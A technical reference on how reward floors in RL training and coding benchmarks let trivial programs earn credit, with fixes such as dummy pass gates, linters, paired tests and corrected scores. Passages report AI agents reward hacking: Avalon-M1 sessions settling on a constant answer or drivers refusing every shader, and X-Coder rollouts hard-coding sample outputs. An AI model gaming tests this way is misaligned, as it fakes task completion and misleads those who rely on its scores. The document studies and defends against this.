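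With partial credit, a floor makes a hard task look easy. Suppose seven rollouts earn 0.3, all of it from trivial tests, and the eighth earns 0.5. The mean is 0.325. The eighth rollout is 0.175 above the mean, and dividing that by the mean gives about 0.54. If we subtract the floor of 0.3 from every reward, the eighth rollout has 0.2 and the others have 0. The mean is then 0.025. The eighth rollout is still 0.175 above the mean, but dividing by the mean now gives 7.

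| Method | Best rollout's advantage with the floor | Without the floor |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Division by the mean | 0.54 | 7 |

The rollout did the same work in both cases, but with the floor it has one-thirteenth as much influence on the model. Because training averages over many tasks, a task with a high floor contributes little even when one rollout has made progress on it. TailRL, which extends MaxRL to partial credit, avoids this problem. A floor that every rollout receives adds the same amount to each rollout's weight, so subtracting the average removes it.

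Zarov and colleagues used a related formula in Avalon-M1's long-horizon trading environments, where the reward is based on wealth. They used GRPO-style advantages for most of their environments, so division by the mean probably did not affect the graphics-driver and WebAssembly tasks.

### When the curriculum follows reward

Many training runs also select which tasks the model practises, and a floor could distort that selection. The sampler for Avalon-M1 tracks the running trend in each environment's average reward and samples more often from environments where the trend is steep, on the theory that a change in reward indicates learning.

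A model's reward also rises when it discovers a constant answer. The sampler would then send the model back to that environment, where it would practise the constant answer. Once every rollout gave that answer, the reward would level off and the sampler would move on, just as it would if the model had mastered the task. This is an inference from the sampler's formula, and Zarov and colleagues do not report that it happened.

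Under their settings, a single reward jump of the largest size the sampler registers would multiply the sampling weight of an environment with no previous trend by about 1.5. A rise of one standard deviation per training step for 20 steps would multiply it by about 3.7. The trend takes about 100 steps to decay by half, and the whole run lasted 200.

A second sampler chooses tasks within each environment by the size of the advantages in a group, counting groups with identical rewards as zero. A group split evenly between constant answers and honest attempts has advantages of +1 and −1, the largest average size possible under GRPO. The task would therefore have high priority while the constant answer was taking over and low priority afterwards.

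The environment sampler may partly correct itself if designers remove a floor during training. It responds to the size of a trend in reward, whether up or down, so after the drop it would return the model to the environment just when honest work had started to be rewarded.

### Avalon-M1's sessions and X-Coder's rollouts

Zarov and colleagues found that 53 of 225 WebAssembly sessions scored exactly the same as the constant answer. This is good evidence that the agents in those sessions were getting the floor score with a trivial answer, because honest partial solutions tend to pass different tests and get different scores.

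They are weaker evidence that training caused this. Zarov and colleagues do not say whether the cluster grew over the run or how the other 172 sessions scored. If most of those sessions scored below 28.74, the update was reinforcing the constant answer. If most scored above 28.74, the update was discouraging that answer, and the cluster may have been weak attempts that were becoming rarer.

The graphics drivers give clearer evidence. The three highest-scoring sessions in that audit all produced drivers that refused every shader. Those sessions almost certainly had above-average rewards in their own groups, so the update would have reinforced them unless a whole group tied. Genuine attempts at a driver in the same groups would have had lower advantages.

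Floors in some of the 147 environments evidently did not prevent learning overall. Avalon-M1-Mini scored 30.6% on ProgramBench as a single agent, compared with 13.1% for Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model. But the two models differ in much more than their exposure to floors, so the comparison can't show how much the floors hindered learning.

X-Coder is a contrasting case. Wu and colleagues trained their models with a pass-rate reward, then inspected 700 rollouts by hand, four for each of 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained a hacking pattern. In 56, the program hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and the other four gave a constant or a similarly empty guess. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test. The one that passed also contained a correct general solution, and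 the hard-coded samples made no difference.

The trivial answers earned nothing under these tests. This fits the Avalon-M1 findings, because a model can learn to collect a floor score only where trivial answers earn one. Nearly all of the visible shader cases had the same correct result, whereas most competitive programming problems need a different output for each input.

The check is limited evidence about training because its 700 rollouts come from an evaluation. The training problems had other tests, and a stored or constant answer may sometimes have earned partial credit on them. Wu and colleagues also mention that the model occasionally exploited edge cases for partial reward later in training. They do not give the rate of hacking patterns before reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether training increased it.

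X-Coder's reward may also have encouraged hopeless answers. A rollout gets −2 if it has no program or the program doesn't compile, 0 if the program compiles but passes no tests, and up to 5 for passing tests. A program that prints the sample answers therefore scores 2 points more than no program. If seven rollouts run out of space before writing any code and the eighth prints the sample answers, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65.

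One failure that Wu and colleagues reproduce looks like this fallback. The model gives up on a solution and announces that it will output something that works for the sample. On another set of LiveCodeBench problems, the average number of failures from running out of space dropped from 21.9 to 11.8 after reinforcement learning, while syntax errors rose from 0 to 8.3. We would expect both changes if the model had learned to submit something rather than nothing, but shorter reasoning could also explain the drop.

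### What better tests did for training

The most direct comparison of good and bad tests comes from HardTests, a collection of programming problems with stricter tests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen3-4B twice with GRPO, once with tests from an older dataset called TACO and once with tests from HardTests. Both runs used the same training set-up and roughly 5,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The team then measured how often each model solved 105 LiveCodeBench problems in one try, and how often at least one of ten tries succeeded.

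| Model | Solved in one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

The model became slightly worse at solving problems in one try when trained with the weaker tests, and slightly better when trained with the stricter ones. With the stricter tests, its success rate within ten tries also rose by 8.6 points.

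The one-try differences are small enough to be noise. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions. It scored 34.00% on one try after training on incorrect solutions, and 32.75% after training on a random mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Adding correct solutions is unlikely to have made the model worse, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. The gap of 7.6 points within ten tries amounts to eight problems out of 105 and is more convincing, though it would also be stronger if it came from several training runs.

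The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a floor. Of the programs by one 7-billion-parameter model that passed the TACO tests, 61% were correct, compared with 79% of those that passed HardTests. Many of the wrong programs that passed were probably serious attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. The TACO tests also rejected more correct programs (21% compared with 8%), which would harm training even if no wrong program passed.

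Part of the difference may still come from trivial answers. If a problem asks for "Yes" or "No" and every test expects "Yes", a program that always prints "Yes" gets the full reward. HardTests guards against this by generating inputs for each possible kind of answer, but it does not report how many TACO problems a constant answer would pass.

Training on filtered tests has also produced good results. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on records of agents working in their ProgramGym environments, whose tests had to reject a dummy program. Its score on ProgramBench rose from 34.87% to 42.84%. This compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so the gain could come entirely from practice at rebuilding programs rather than from filtering the tests.

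None of these studies trains the same model on the same tasks while changing only the floor. The evidence that floors harm training therefore consists of trivial behaviour that appeared in some training runs, experiments that changed the floor along with other things, and the arithmetic.

### Can a small floor help a weak model start?

The argument for tolerating a floor is that a weak model needs some reward to begin learning. Wu and colleagues chose partial credit partly because earlier work had found that it speeds up learning. A floor extends this benefit to models that can't yet pass any demanding test. If seven programs crash and one runs without doing anything useful, a reward for finishing without a crash teaches the model to write programs that run.

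That lesson is useful because a working program also has to run. But the floor stops teaching once every rollout collects it, and before then it helps only if honest attempts can collect it too. Suppose a trivial policy passes all the trivial tests and nothing else, while an honest attempt passes a share c of them and a share s of the other tests. The honest attempt gets the higher reward if

s > f(1 − c) / (1 − f)

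| Floor (f) | Trivial tests the honest attempt passes (c) | Other tests it must pass to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | More than 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 100% | Any |
| 0.3 | 90% | More than 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 50% | More than 21% |
| 0.3 | 0% | More than 43% |

A small floor does little harm even if honest attempts miss half of it, and a large floor is harmless if honest attempts earn all of it. Help text may come close to the second case, since an agent can copy the text first and then build the program behind it. The shader tests are at the other extreme, since an unfinished compiler is likely to fail many of the tests that a program can pass by rejecting every input.

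Floors that designers add on purpose can fail the same test. In the staged reward for Python described earlier, a program that prints one character earns 0.6, while an ambitious program that has valid syntax but crashes earns 0.2. The reward for printing helps a model whose programs print nothing, but it also favours avoiding any code that might crash. The small model trained on Lua similarly learned to print a fixed string for partial credit.

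A designer can keep early credit for genuine attempts by making the reward for easy tests depend on passing harder ones. A designer can also train the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 17.5% to 60.3% on LiveCodeBench, and reinforcement learning then added only 2.6 points. They also found that better-prepared models earned higher rewards under the same reinforcement learning set-up. A model that already solves many problems gets its early reward from real tests, so it has little need for a floor.

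## How does a dummy pass gate work, and what does it miss?

Designers can use a dummy pass gate to look for trivial credit before they train or rank any model. They run a dummy program against the tests, then delete or rewrite every test it passes. ProgramGym and ProgramBench both use such a gate, along with checks for other faults.

### The procedure in ProgramGym

Yang and colleagues, who built ProgramGym, keep a test only if it survives four checks. Let B* be the reference program, B₀ the dummy program, and t(B) the result of running test t on program B. L(t) is the set of serious faults that a linter, a tool that reads code without running it, finds in the test. The final suite contains every test for which

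t(B*) = pass, and t¹(B*) = t²(B*), and t(B₀) = fail, and L(t) is empty

Here t¹ and t² are two separate runs. The pipeline applies the checks as follows:

1. It runs the test on the reference program and rejects it if it fails.
2. It runs the test on the reference program twice, in separate working directories so that leftover files can't affect the result. If the two runs disagree, it rejects the test as unstable.
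3. It replaces the reference program with a dummy that produces no meaningful output, and keeps the test's scripts and inputs the same. If the test still passes, it rejects the test.
4. It runs a linter with 37 rules. A finding at the "error" level excludes the test, and a "warning" only asks for a review.

After each round, the gate also gives the agent that writes the tests a list of faulty tests, with the location of each fault and a suggested fix. The agent repairs those tests before writing more. It has 5 to 20 rounds, depending on the complexity of the original program, but stops early if it reaches 80% coverage or makes too little progress. The final suite excludes tests that still fail a check at the end.

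Yang and colleagues show the effect on one module of a project called violet. By the fourth round, the linter pass rate had risen from 0% to 98.3%, and the share of tests that the dummy passed had fallen from 1.41% to 0%. The starting figures suggest that the two checks find very different faults, since the linter rejected essentially everything while the dummy passed very few tests.

One module is weak evidence of how much the dummy check contributes. The finished environments contain 665,512 tests, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many each check rejected. They also did not train a model on unfiltered tests for comparison.

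Their training results are also inconclusive. Fine-tuning raised the model's average pass rate on ProgramBench by 8 points, but the share of tasks on which it passed at least 75% of the tests fell from 18.0% to 9.5%. The share on which it passed at least half rose only from 40.5% to 43.5%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from tasks where the model had previously passed few tests. Fewer failed builds or better copying of surface behaviour, such as help text, could explain this.

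### What the linter looks for

ProgramBench's linter has 21 rules, 14 of which Yang and colleagues rate as high severity. Most of the rules describe assertions that are too easy to satisfy. An assertion is a line in a test that states what must be true for the test to pass. The table groups the main patterns, and its right-hand column is an inference about which programs would benefit.

| Weak pattern | What could pass |
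|---|---|
| No assertion, an empty test, or a condition that is always true | Any program |
| Checking only that the exit code is 0, or that it is one of several values | Any program that stops with an accepted code |
| Checking only exit codes, the length of the output, or whether it consists of digits | A program that prints enough characters of any kind |
| Looking for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters | A help or error message that happens to contain it |
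| Accepting either of two results | A program that always gives one of them |
| Checking a result only if some condition holds | A program that never meets the condition |
| Checking every item in a list without first checking that the list has any | A silent program, because a claim about every item of an empty list is true |
| Checking only that some text is absent | A silent program |
| Checking that a file exists but not what it contains | A program that creates an empty file |
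| Mentioning a file of expected output but never comparing with it, or writing that file during the test | Almost any program |

One example from Yang and colleagues' generated tests reads a program's output as JSON, a common data format, and asserts that the result isn't empty. This code sits inside a block that catches and ignores every exception. In Python, a failed assertion is itself an exception, so the test can't fail, even if the program crashes.

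ProgramBench's linter sends weak tests back to the agent for revision, but a weak test can stay in the suite if the agent never fixes it, because the final filter removes only tests that fail on the reference program or pass on the dummy. ProgramGym excludes weak tests when its linter reports an error. A short text match triggers only a warning, but tests that check for a generic word such as "success" or "error" are excluded. That rule would catch many of the tests that a program could pass by printing "error" every time.

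Unlike a dummy program, a linter doesn't depend on anyone guessing the right useless behaviour. But it checks the form of an assertion, not what the assertion requires of a program, so it doesn't stop programs from passing tests by printing help text.

### How much the checks removed in ProgramBench

ProgramBench's stricter checking gave the test-writing agent feedback from the linter and from runs on the reference and dummy programs. This cut the average dummy pass rate, the fraction of a task's tests that the dummy program passes, from 18.5% to 3.7%. Yang and colleagues then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, which affected 24 of the 200 tasks.

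These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 3.7% is an average over all 200 tasks and only 24 had any such tests, the dummy must have passed an average of about 31% of the tests on those 24. But Yang and colleagues report that the feedback eliminated the cases where a dummy could pass a large fraction of a task's tests. The 3.7% may therefore come from a different set of tasks or an earlier version of the suites.

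The fall from 18.5% to 3.7% also overstates how much harder the tests became for other useless programs. The test-writing agent learned which tests this dummy passed and had to rewrite them. The easiest rewrite is to add an assertion that this dummy fails, such as a requirement that the program print something, but another useless program might still pass. A fairer measurement would use a second dummy whose results the agent never receives.

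The lower pass rates of four real models, described earlier, are independent evidence that the tests became harder overall, but they don't show how much a useless program other than the dummy could still score.

### Three published tests, step by step

ProgramBench's published examples show how the parts of a test work together to reject useless programs.

**zstd.** This program compresses files, and its `--test` option reports whether a compressed file is intact. The test does the following:

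1. It creates a file of 4,096 random bytes and has the program compress it.
2. It runs `--test` on the compressed file and requires exit code 0.
3. It overwrites the middle byte of the compressed file.
4. It runs `--test` again and requires an exit code other than 0.

To pass, a program must respond differently to two files that differ by one byte. A program that fails on every input would satisfy step 4 but not step 2. A silent program that always exits with 0 satisfies step 2, but it never creates the compressed file that step 3 needs, and it would fail step 4 even if it got that far.

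The test doesn't check that the program compresses anything. A program could pass by storing the original bytes with a checksum (a short number computed from the data). Writing such a program takes some real work, so this is a weak test and not part of the floor.

The published code also has a small flaw that occasionally makes correct programs fail. Step 3 overwrites the middle byte with 255. Compression can't shrink random data, so zstd stores those bytes almost unchanged, and the middle one is already 255 about once in 256 runs. When that happens, step 3 changes nothing and a correct program fails step 4. Running the test twice would miss this flaw about 99.2% of the time, and running it ten times would miss it about 96% of the time. Repetition removes tests that often give different results, but tests that rarely fail remain and slightly lower the ceiling.

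For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) reused the tests for 165 ProgramBench tasks but had to filter them again. They removed tests that gave inconsistent results, needed the internet or exceeded the study's limits on computing resources, which shrank the suites by 5.7% on average. The paper doesn't report the three causes separately, so the share of tests that gave inconsistent results is unknown.

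In the **DuckDB** database test described earlier, the program imports a small file and selects the names with values above 150. Only Bob qualifies. The table shows which of the test's three assertions some useless programs would satisfy.

| Program | Exit code is 0 | "Bob" is present | "Alice" is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always fails | No | No | Yes |
| Prints its help text | Yes | No | Yes |
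| Prints the whole data file | Yes | Yes | No |

If the test checked only that "Alice" is absent, the first three programs would pass. They fail because the test also requires them to print "Bob". The check on "Alice" is still useful because the program in the last row fails no other check. That program resembles the τ-bench agent that sends the customer the whole database.

The FFmpeg test has the program generate a short silent sound file and checks that the output starts with the four letters that mark this file type. It then feeds that file back and requires an exact copy as output. A program that only copies its input to its output would pass the second half but fail the first, where there is no input to copy. If the test had supplied a ready-made sound file instead, the copying program would have passed, and a dummy that outputs nothing would not have exposed the problem.

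These tests also show that a linter can flag useful tests. The zstd test checks only exit codes, so ProgramBench's rules should flag it and ProgramGym's should exclude it. The DuckDB test also breaks a ProgramBench rule, because the text "Bob" has only three characters, although ProgramGym would only issue a warning. Yet both tests reject every useless program considered here. The agent could fix the DuckDB test by comparing the complete output. The zstd test is harder to improve because the program uses its exit code to report a damaged file.

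### A gate removes only what its dummy passes

The main limit of the gate follows from how it works. Suppose a suite has K tests and the dummy passes D of them. Another useless program passes P tests, including O that the dummy also passes. After the gate, the second program scores

(P − O) / (K − D)

In the invented example from the start of this reference, K = 1,000, P = 120, and D and O are both 40, so the help-text program still scores 80/960, or 8.3%.

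The gate can raise a trivial program's score, because it makes the test suite smaller. If the help-text program passed only the 80 help tests and none of the 40 that the gate removes, its score would rise from 8.0% to 8.3%.

The obvious extension is to use several dummies. The following set is a proposal, and neither ProgramBench nor ProgramGym reports running one like it.

| Dummy | What it does | Tests it would expose |
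|---|---|---|
| Silent | Prints nothing and exits with 0 | Those that check only for a normal exit or for missing text |
| Always failing | Prints "error" and exits with 1 | Those that check only that the program rejects bad input |
| Echo | Copies its input to its output | Those where the right output is the input, such as formatting a file that is already tidy |
| Help text | Prints stored help, version and usage-error messages | Those that a copied message can pass |

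The first three dummies could be the same for every task. A script could build the fourth by running the reference program with its help options and storing the output. Running all four on ProgramBench's 248,853 tests would take about a million runs but no language model.

The four dummies also cover some combinations of their behaviours. For example, a program that prints help text when asked for help and otherwise fails will respond to any single-run test exactly as one of the dummies does. If that response passes, the gate has already deleted the test, so the combined program scores zero on the single-run tests that remain. The argument doesn't extend to tests that run the program several times, since the combined program could behave like one dummy on the first run and like another on the second.

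Labelling the tests that the help-text dummy passes makes more sense than deleting them, because the benchmark can then report them separately. No dummy in the set would expose a wrapper.

### Deleting error tests or pairing them

Error-handling tests are the hardest case for a gate, because they are worth keeping even though a program that rejects every input can pass them.

The graphics-driver environment in Avalon-M1 shows how badly deletion can go wrong. Suppose a simplified version has 100 shaders, 93 faulty and 7 valid, and each test checks only whether the driver accepts or refuses one shader.

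| Treatment | Tests left | Refuse everything | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93% | 7% |
| Delete what an accept-all dummy passes | 93 | 100% | 0% |
| Delete what a refuse-all dummy passes | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| Delete what either dummy passes | 0 | No score | No score |
| Pair each faulty shader with a valid one | 93 | 0% | 0% |

Each test has only two possible answers, so one of the two constant-answer dummies must pass it. A gate that uses both dummies therefore deletes every test, while a gate that uses only one leaves a suite on which the opposite constant answer gets full marks.

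Which tests the gate removes therefore depends on the dummy's exit code. If a silent dummy exits with 0, the tests that require the program to fail stay in the suite, and a program that always fails can pass them. If it exits with 1, the gate removes many of those tests but keeps the ones that require only a normal exit. ProgramGym and ProgramBench describe their dummies without giving the exit code.

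Pairing solves the problem by putting a positive check and a negative check in the same test, as the zstd test does. In the last row of the table, a driver passes a test only if it accepts the valid shader and refuses the faulty one. A real compiler that accepts 60% of valid shaders and refuses 50% of faulty ones would pass about 30% of the pairs, if its mistakes on the two kinds are unrelated. With separate tests, the same compiler would score about 51%, compared with 93% for refusing everything. Refusing everything would pass none of the pairs, because each one includes a valid shader that must be accepted.

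The two shaders in each pair should be as similar as possible, such as a valid shader and a copy of it with one deliberate mistake. If the valid shaders are all short and the faulty ones all long, a program could tell them apart by length.

One drawback of pairing is that someone has to supply the valid inputs. Another is that each of the 7 valid shaders in this example appears in 13 or 14 pairs, so a driver that mishandles one shader fails all of its pairs. The pass rate was used to give credit for partial progress, and pairing reduces that credit. A driver that accepts or refuses at random also still passes about a quarter of the pairs. Deleting the error tests is easier and does little harm if a suite has only a few, but pairing is better if they make up most of the suite.

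### Nearly correct programs and exact matching

A dummy program shows whether a test accepts useless code. To find out whether the test accepts code that is nearly right, researchers use mutants, which are copies of the correct program with one deliberate fault. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

TestSuiteBench uses mutants to measure how well agents write tests from a written specification. Egashira and colleagues picked six existing tests for each section of a program's specification and had agents create mutants by altering the program so that each chosen test would fail. They kept the best three mutants per section and refined them to break as little else as possible. They then dropped any mutant that passed its chosen test or failed more than 20% of unrelated tests. This left an average of 74 mutants per program, and 73% of them fail exactly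 one of the existing tests.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that killed 55.5% of the mutants. Most of its tests were valid, with 96.1% passing on the original program. One of its weak tests ran a program to generate a command-completion script for Elvish, a command-line shell. The mutant produced a script for a different shell, Zsh, but the test still passed because it only checked that the script was long and mentioned certain commands. A silent dummy would have failed this test, so a dummy pass gate would have kept it.

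However, a high share of killed mutants doesn't guarantee a low floor. In a hypothetical suite of 1,000 tests, 600 demanding tests might kill every mutant while a silent program passes the other 400. The suite gets a perfect mutation score because a mutant counts as killed if it fails any one test, but the silent program still scores 0.4. Conversely, a suite of just one demanding test has a floor of zero but kills few mutants.

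Mutants would also be difficult to use as a gate on individual tests. The median program in TestSuiteBench has 67 mutants and 679 tests. Since most mutants fail only one test, well under half of the tests can kill even one mutant, and a rule that kept only those would delete many good tests. Designers would need many more mutants, and an agent has to write each one. Dummies take much less work to make and are enough to find the floor.

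Another option is to compare the program's complete output with the original's, as MirrorCode does. This removes most of the weak patterns in the linter's list, because a program can no longer pass by printing one expected word or enough characters. A silent program passes only where the correct output is empty. However, if the comparison covers only normal output and the exit code, a program that fails silently may still pass many error tests, since programs usually send error messages to a separate channel. Exact comparison also doesn't prevent a program from passing tests with copied help text.

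Exact comparison can reject correct programs over details such as the last digit of a calculation or the order of results when any order is valid. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's developers dealt with this by manually selecting four programs that a human could feasibly rebuild under similar conditions. ProgramGym's linter instead warns about tests that seem to require exact decimal numbers or a fixed order.

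None of the four checks in ProgramGym's formula can establish that a test is fair, because they treat whatever the original program does as correct, including its faults. Egashira and colleagues corrected 34 cases by hand, for problems such as ProgramBench tests that required a crash at a particular line of the source code. Such a test passes on the original every time and fails on any dummy, so the gate keeps it.

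### Checking the whole score

A gate on individual tests can't help when the trivial credit comes from the scoring formula. The retrosynthesis grader, for example, rewarded similarity, so there was no single bad test to delete. Such a gate also can't fix a scale whose zero point lies below the simplest predictor's score.

The stub tests that Zarov and colleagues adopted cover these cases because they check the final score, so they detect trivial credit from any source, including formulas that turn results into partial credit. Designers can still keep a few error tests that a stub passes, as long as those tests add little to the total. If designers rerun the stubs after every change to an environment, they will notice when new tests or a new formula raise the stubs' score.

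A high stub score doesn't show which part of the grader is at fault, whereas a test-level gate produces a list of tests to repair. The two methods work well together because the gate helps improve the test suite and the stub programs check the score the model will actually receive. Both methods depend on someone thinking to try a useless program that exposes the flaw.

Past attempts by real agents can reveal useless programs that nobody thought of. One clue is a cluster of identical scores, such as the 53 WebAssembly sessions that ended at exactly 28.74.

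A cluster of scores needs further inspection before anyone calls it a floor, because submissions that don't build all score zero and complete solutions may all get the maximum.

Finding no cluster proves even less. The three graphics drivers that refused every shader scored between 0.71 and 0.76, so a search for identical totals could have missed them. Any randomness in the grading would spread the scores further. Comparing which tests each session passed would reveal more than comparing totals, because all three drivers would have passed the refusal tests and failed every test that required a working shader.

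## How can a score be corrected for what trivial behaviour earns?

Once designers know what the stub programs earn, they can change the scale instead of the tests, so that trivial behaviour earns about zero.

### Subtracting the floor

Suppose a trivial policy passes a share f of the tests, and a correct reference solution passes those tests and others, for a total share of c. The remaining c − f are tests that take skill and that a correct program can pass. If a model passes every trivial test and a share s of the skilled ones, its score is

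S = f + (c − f)s

Solving for s gives the linear correction:

s = (S − f) / (c − f)

After the correction, the trivial policy scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. In the invented example with 1,000 tests, the help-text program passes 120, so f = 0.12, and c = 1. A model that passes 560 tests scores 0.56 before the correction and 0.44 / 0.88 = 0.50 after it. This is the share of the other 880 tests that the model passed (440).

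Fleiss' kappa, which Yang and colleagues used to measure agreement between judges, has the same form, with the agreement expected by chance as the floor and 1 as the ceiling.

#### When the model misses trivial tests

The correction assumes that the model passes every test that the trivial policy passes. If the model passes only a share k of those tests, its corrected score is too low by f(1 − k) / (c − f). In the earlier ranking example, the floor was 0.3 and Model B passed half of the trivial tests. The correction turns its score of 0.29 into −0.01, even though the model passed 20% of the other tests.

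On the airline tasks in τ-bench, the idle agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks, and the best agent on the later leaderboard passes 28. The correction gives (28 − 19) / (50 − 19), or 29%, which is the best agent's pass rate on the other 31 tasks if it passes all 19 that the idle agent does. But a capable agent can fail some of those 19, for instance by granting a refund it should have refused. If the best agent passed only 10 of them, it must have passed 18 of the other 31, or 58%. We can't tell from the total alone which figure is closer to the truth.

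The assumption would probably fail on some ProgramBench runs too. Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that roughly 18% of their runs passed between 0% and 5% of the tests. If a help-text program passed 10% of the tests on every task, all of those runs would score below it, perhaps in many cases because the submitted code did not build.

#### What a negative score means

A negative corrected score means that the submission earned less than the trivial policy, but the submission can still contain useful work. In the invented example, a program that fails to compile scores 0, which becomes −0.14 after correction. But the best honest graphics driver in Avalon-M1 would also get a negative score, because drivers that refused every shader earned more.

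A benchmark should keep negative corrected scores for individual tasks when it calculates the average, because replacing them with zero restores some of the credit that the correction removed. Suppose a policy with no skill scores 0.05 above the floor on half of the tasks and 0.05 below it on the other half. With f = 0.12, its corrected scores are +0.057 and −0.057, which average to zero. Replacing the negative scores with zero raises the average to 0.028.

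#### One floor or one for each task

The correction also works better with a separate floor for each task. In the earlier example with two tasks, one had a floor of 60% and the other had none, and model D wrongly ranked above model C. Correcting each task separately gives C an average of 50% and D an average of 45%, which are their true shares of the non-trivial tests. Correcting the overall scores with the average floor of 30% gives C 37% and D 51%. D still ranks above C because applying the same linear correction to every model's total can't change their order.

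However, correcting each task can make the result noisy. If a task has a floor of 0.9 and a ceiling of 1, the formula divides by 0.1, so a random variation of 0.02 in the raw score becomes 0.2 in the corrected one. It would be better to rewrite such a task or leave it out.

The corrected score also depends on how thoroughly someone searched for trivial policies. In the invented example, if an untried program would have scored 0.20, the model's corrected score should be 0.45 instead of 0.50. A published correction therefore needs to include the raw score, the ceiling and the list of policies tried.

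### Tasks that ask for acceptance or rejection

A single floor is awkward when a program must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, because the score for always giving the same answer depends on the proportion of valid inputs in the tests. In the shader example, rejecting everything scores 93% and accepting everything scores 7%.

One way to stop constant answers from earning reward is to multiply a program's pass rates on valid and invalid inputs. Let p be the share of valid inputs that the program accepts and q the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. A program that accepts everything has p = 1 and q = 0, and one that rejects everything has p = 0 and q = 1, so both get a product of 0.

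Random answers still earn reward under this rule. A program that flips a fair coin for each input accepts half of the valid ones and rejects half of the invalid ones, so its product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A program that accepts each input with probability a has p = a and q = 1 − a, so its product a(1 − a) is above zero unless a is 0 or 1.

Youden's J, a measure that adds the rates instead of multiplying them, avoids this:

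J = p + q − 1

For the random program, J = a + (1 − a) − 1 = 0 for any a. The fourth row of the table describes the imperfect compiler from the discussion of paired tests.

| Behaviour | p | q | Product pq | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Imperfect compiler | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
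| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the score is the product pq, the imperfect compiler scores barely higher than the coin. Pairing has the same weakness, because a program whose mistakes on the two kinds of input are unrelated also passes pairs at a rate of pq.

#### The coin-flipper in Avalon-M1

Zarov and colleagues found a product of this kind in a cryptography environment. The grader ran each program on recorded valid and invalid inputs, then multiplied the two pass rates within each group of inputs. They calculated by simulation that a program that flipped a coin for each input would have scored about 12,200. A partial reference implementation, which did some of the real work, scored 1,500.

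If the coin-flipper earned the expected quarter of the credit in every group, the maximum score would be about 48,800. The partial implementation earned about 3% of that, perhaps because it handled a few groups well and gave a constant verdict in the rest, which would earn nothing.

The simulated program based each coin flip on the input's identifier, so it would have given the same verdict every time it saw that input, and running the tests twice would not have exposed it as random. Because the score comes from a simulation, it shows a fault in the scoring rule, not a hack that agents had learned.

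#### Balanced credit

Another option is to average the pass rates of the classes, so that each class has equal weight however many inputs it contains. With two classes, the balanced score is

B = (p + q) / 2

Refusing every shader now earns 0.5 instead of 0.93. Accepting everything and flipping a coin also earn 0.5, so the floor is 0.5 for all of these policies. Applying the linear correction gives

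(B − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = p + q − 1

which is Youden's J. With three possible answers, the balanced floor is one third, and the linear correction again brings it to zero.

The drawback of a balanced score is that each test in a small class gets a lot of weight. In the example with 93 faulty shaders and 7 valid ones, each valid shader is worth about 7% of the score and each faulty one about 0.5%. One mistake on a valid shader therefore lowers the score about as much as 13 mistakes on faulty ones. Adding more valid shaders would reduce the weight of each one.

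Raising negative values to zero gives credit for guessing, especially in small groups. With one valid and one invalid input, a coin-flipper gets both right a quarter of the time (J = 1), both wrong a quarter of the time (J = −1), and one right otherwise (J = 0), so its average is zero. If the grader raises each −1 to 0, the average becomes 0.25, the same as under the product. With ten inputs of each kind, raising negative values to zero still gives an average of about 0.09.

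### Setting the zero point at the simplest predictor

For tasks that involve predicting a number, designers can build the correction into the scale by giving a score of 0 to the error a trivial predictor would make.

In the earlier house-price example, this change lowered the average-price predictor's score from 0.625 to 0 and the better model's score from 0.8125 to 0.5. The linear correction gives the same scores, since (0.8125 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.5.

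It makes sense to set a score's zero point with the best of several trivial predictors, because the average is not always the best one. When forecasting tomorrow's temperature, for example, repeating today's temperature usually gives a smaller error than predicting the yearly average. If the average set the zero point, repeating today's temperature would usually still score above zero.

Moving the zero point of a score doesn't make honest attempts more rewarding than trivial ones. In the retrosynthesis environment, setting zero at 0.67, the score for copying the product, would make the average honest wrong answer negative, so an agent that is rarely right would still score higher by copying.

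### Giving credit for easy tests only alongside hard ones

Zarov and colleagues list a further option, which is to give credit for trivially answerable cases in proportion to the pass rate on the others. If f is the share of trivial tests, k the share of those that a program passes, and s its pass rate on the remaining tests, the reward is

R = (1 − f)s + fks

The first term is the usual credit for the harder tests. The second is the credit for the trivial tests, multiplied by s.

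The help-text program in the invented example passes all 120 trivial tests and none of the other 880, so s = 0 and R = 0. The model that passed 560 tests has s = 440 / 880 = 0.50. It gets 440 points for the non-trivial tests and half of the 120 points for the trivial ones, so R = 500 / 1,000 = 0.50. This matches the linear correction because the model passed every trivial test.

The two methods differ when a model misses some of the easy tests. Model B got −0.01 from the linear correction but gets 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.17 from the other method. It loses a little because its help pages are wrong but keeps the credit for its working functions.

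To use this rule, designers need to know which tests are trivial, so they have to run dummy programs and record the result of each test. The rule also gives weak models little reward for doing the easy work. If a model passes 1% of the harder tests, passing all 120 help tests adds only 0.0012 to its reward.

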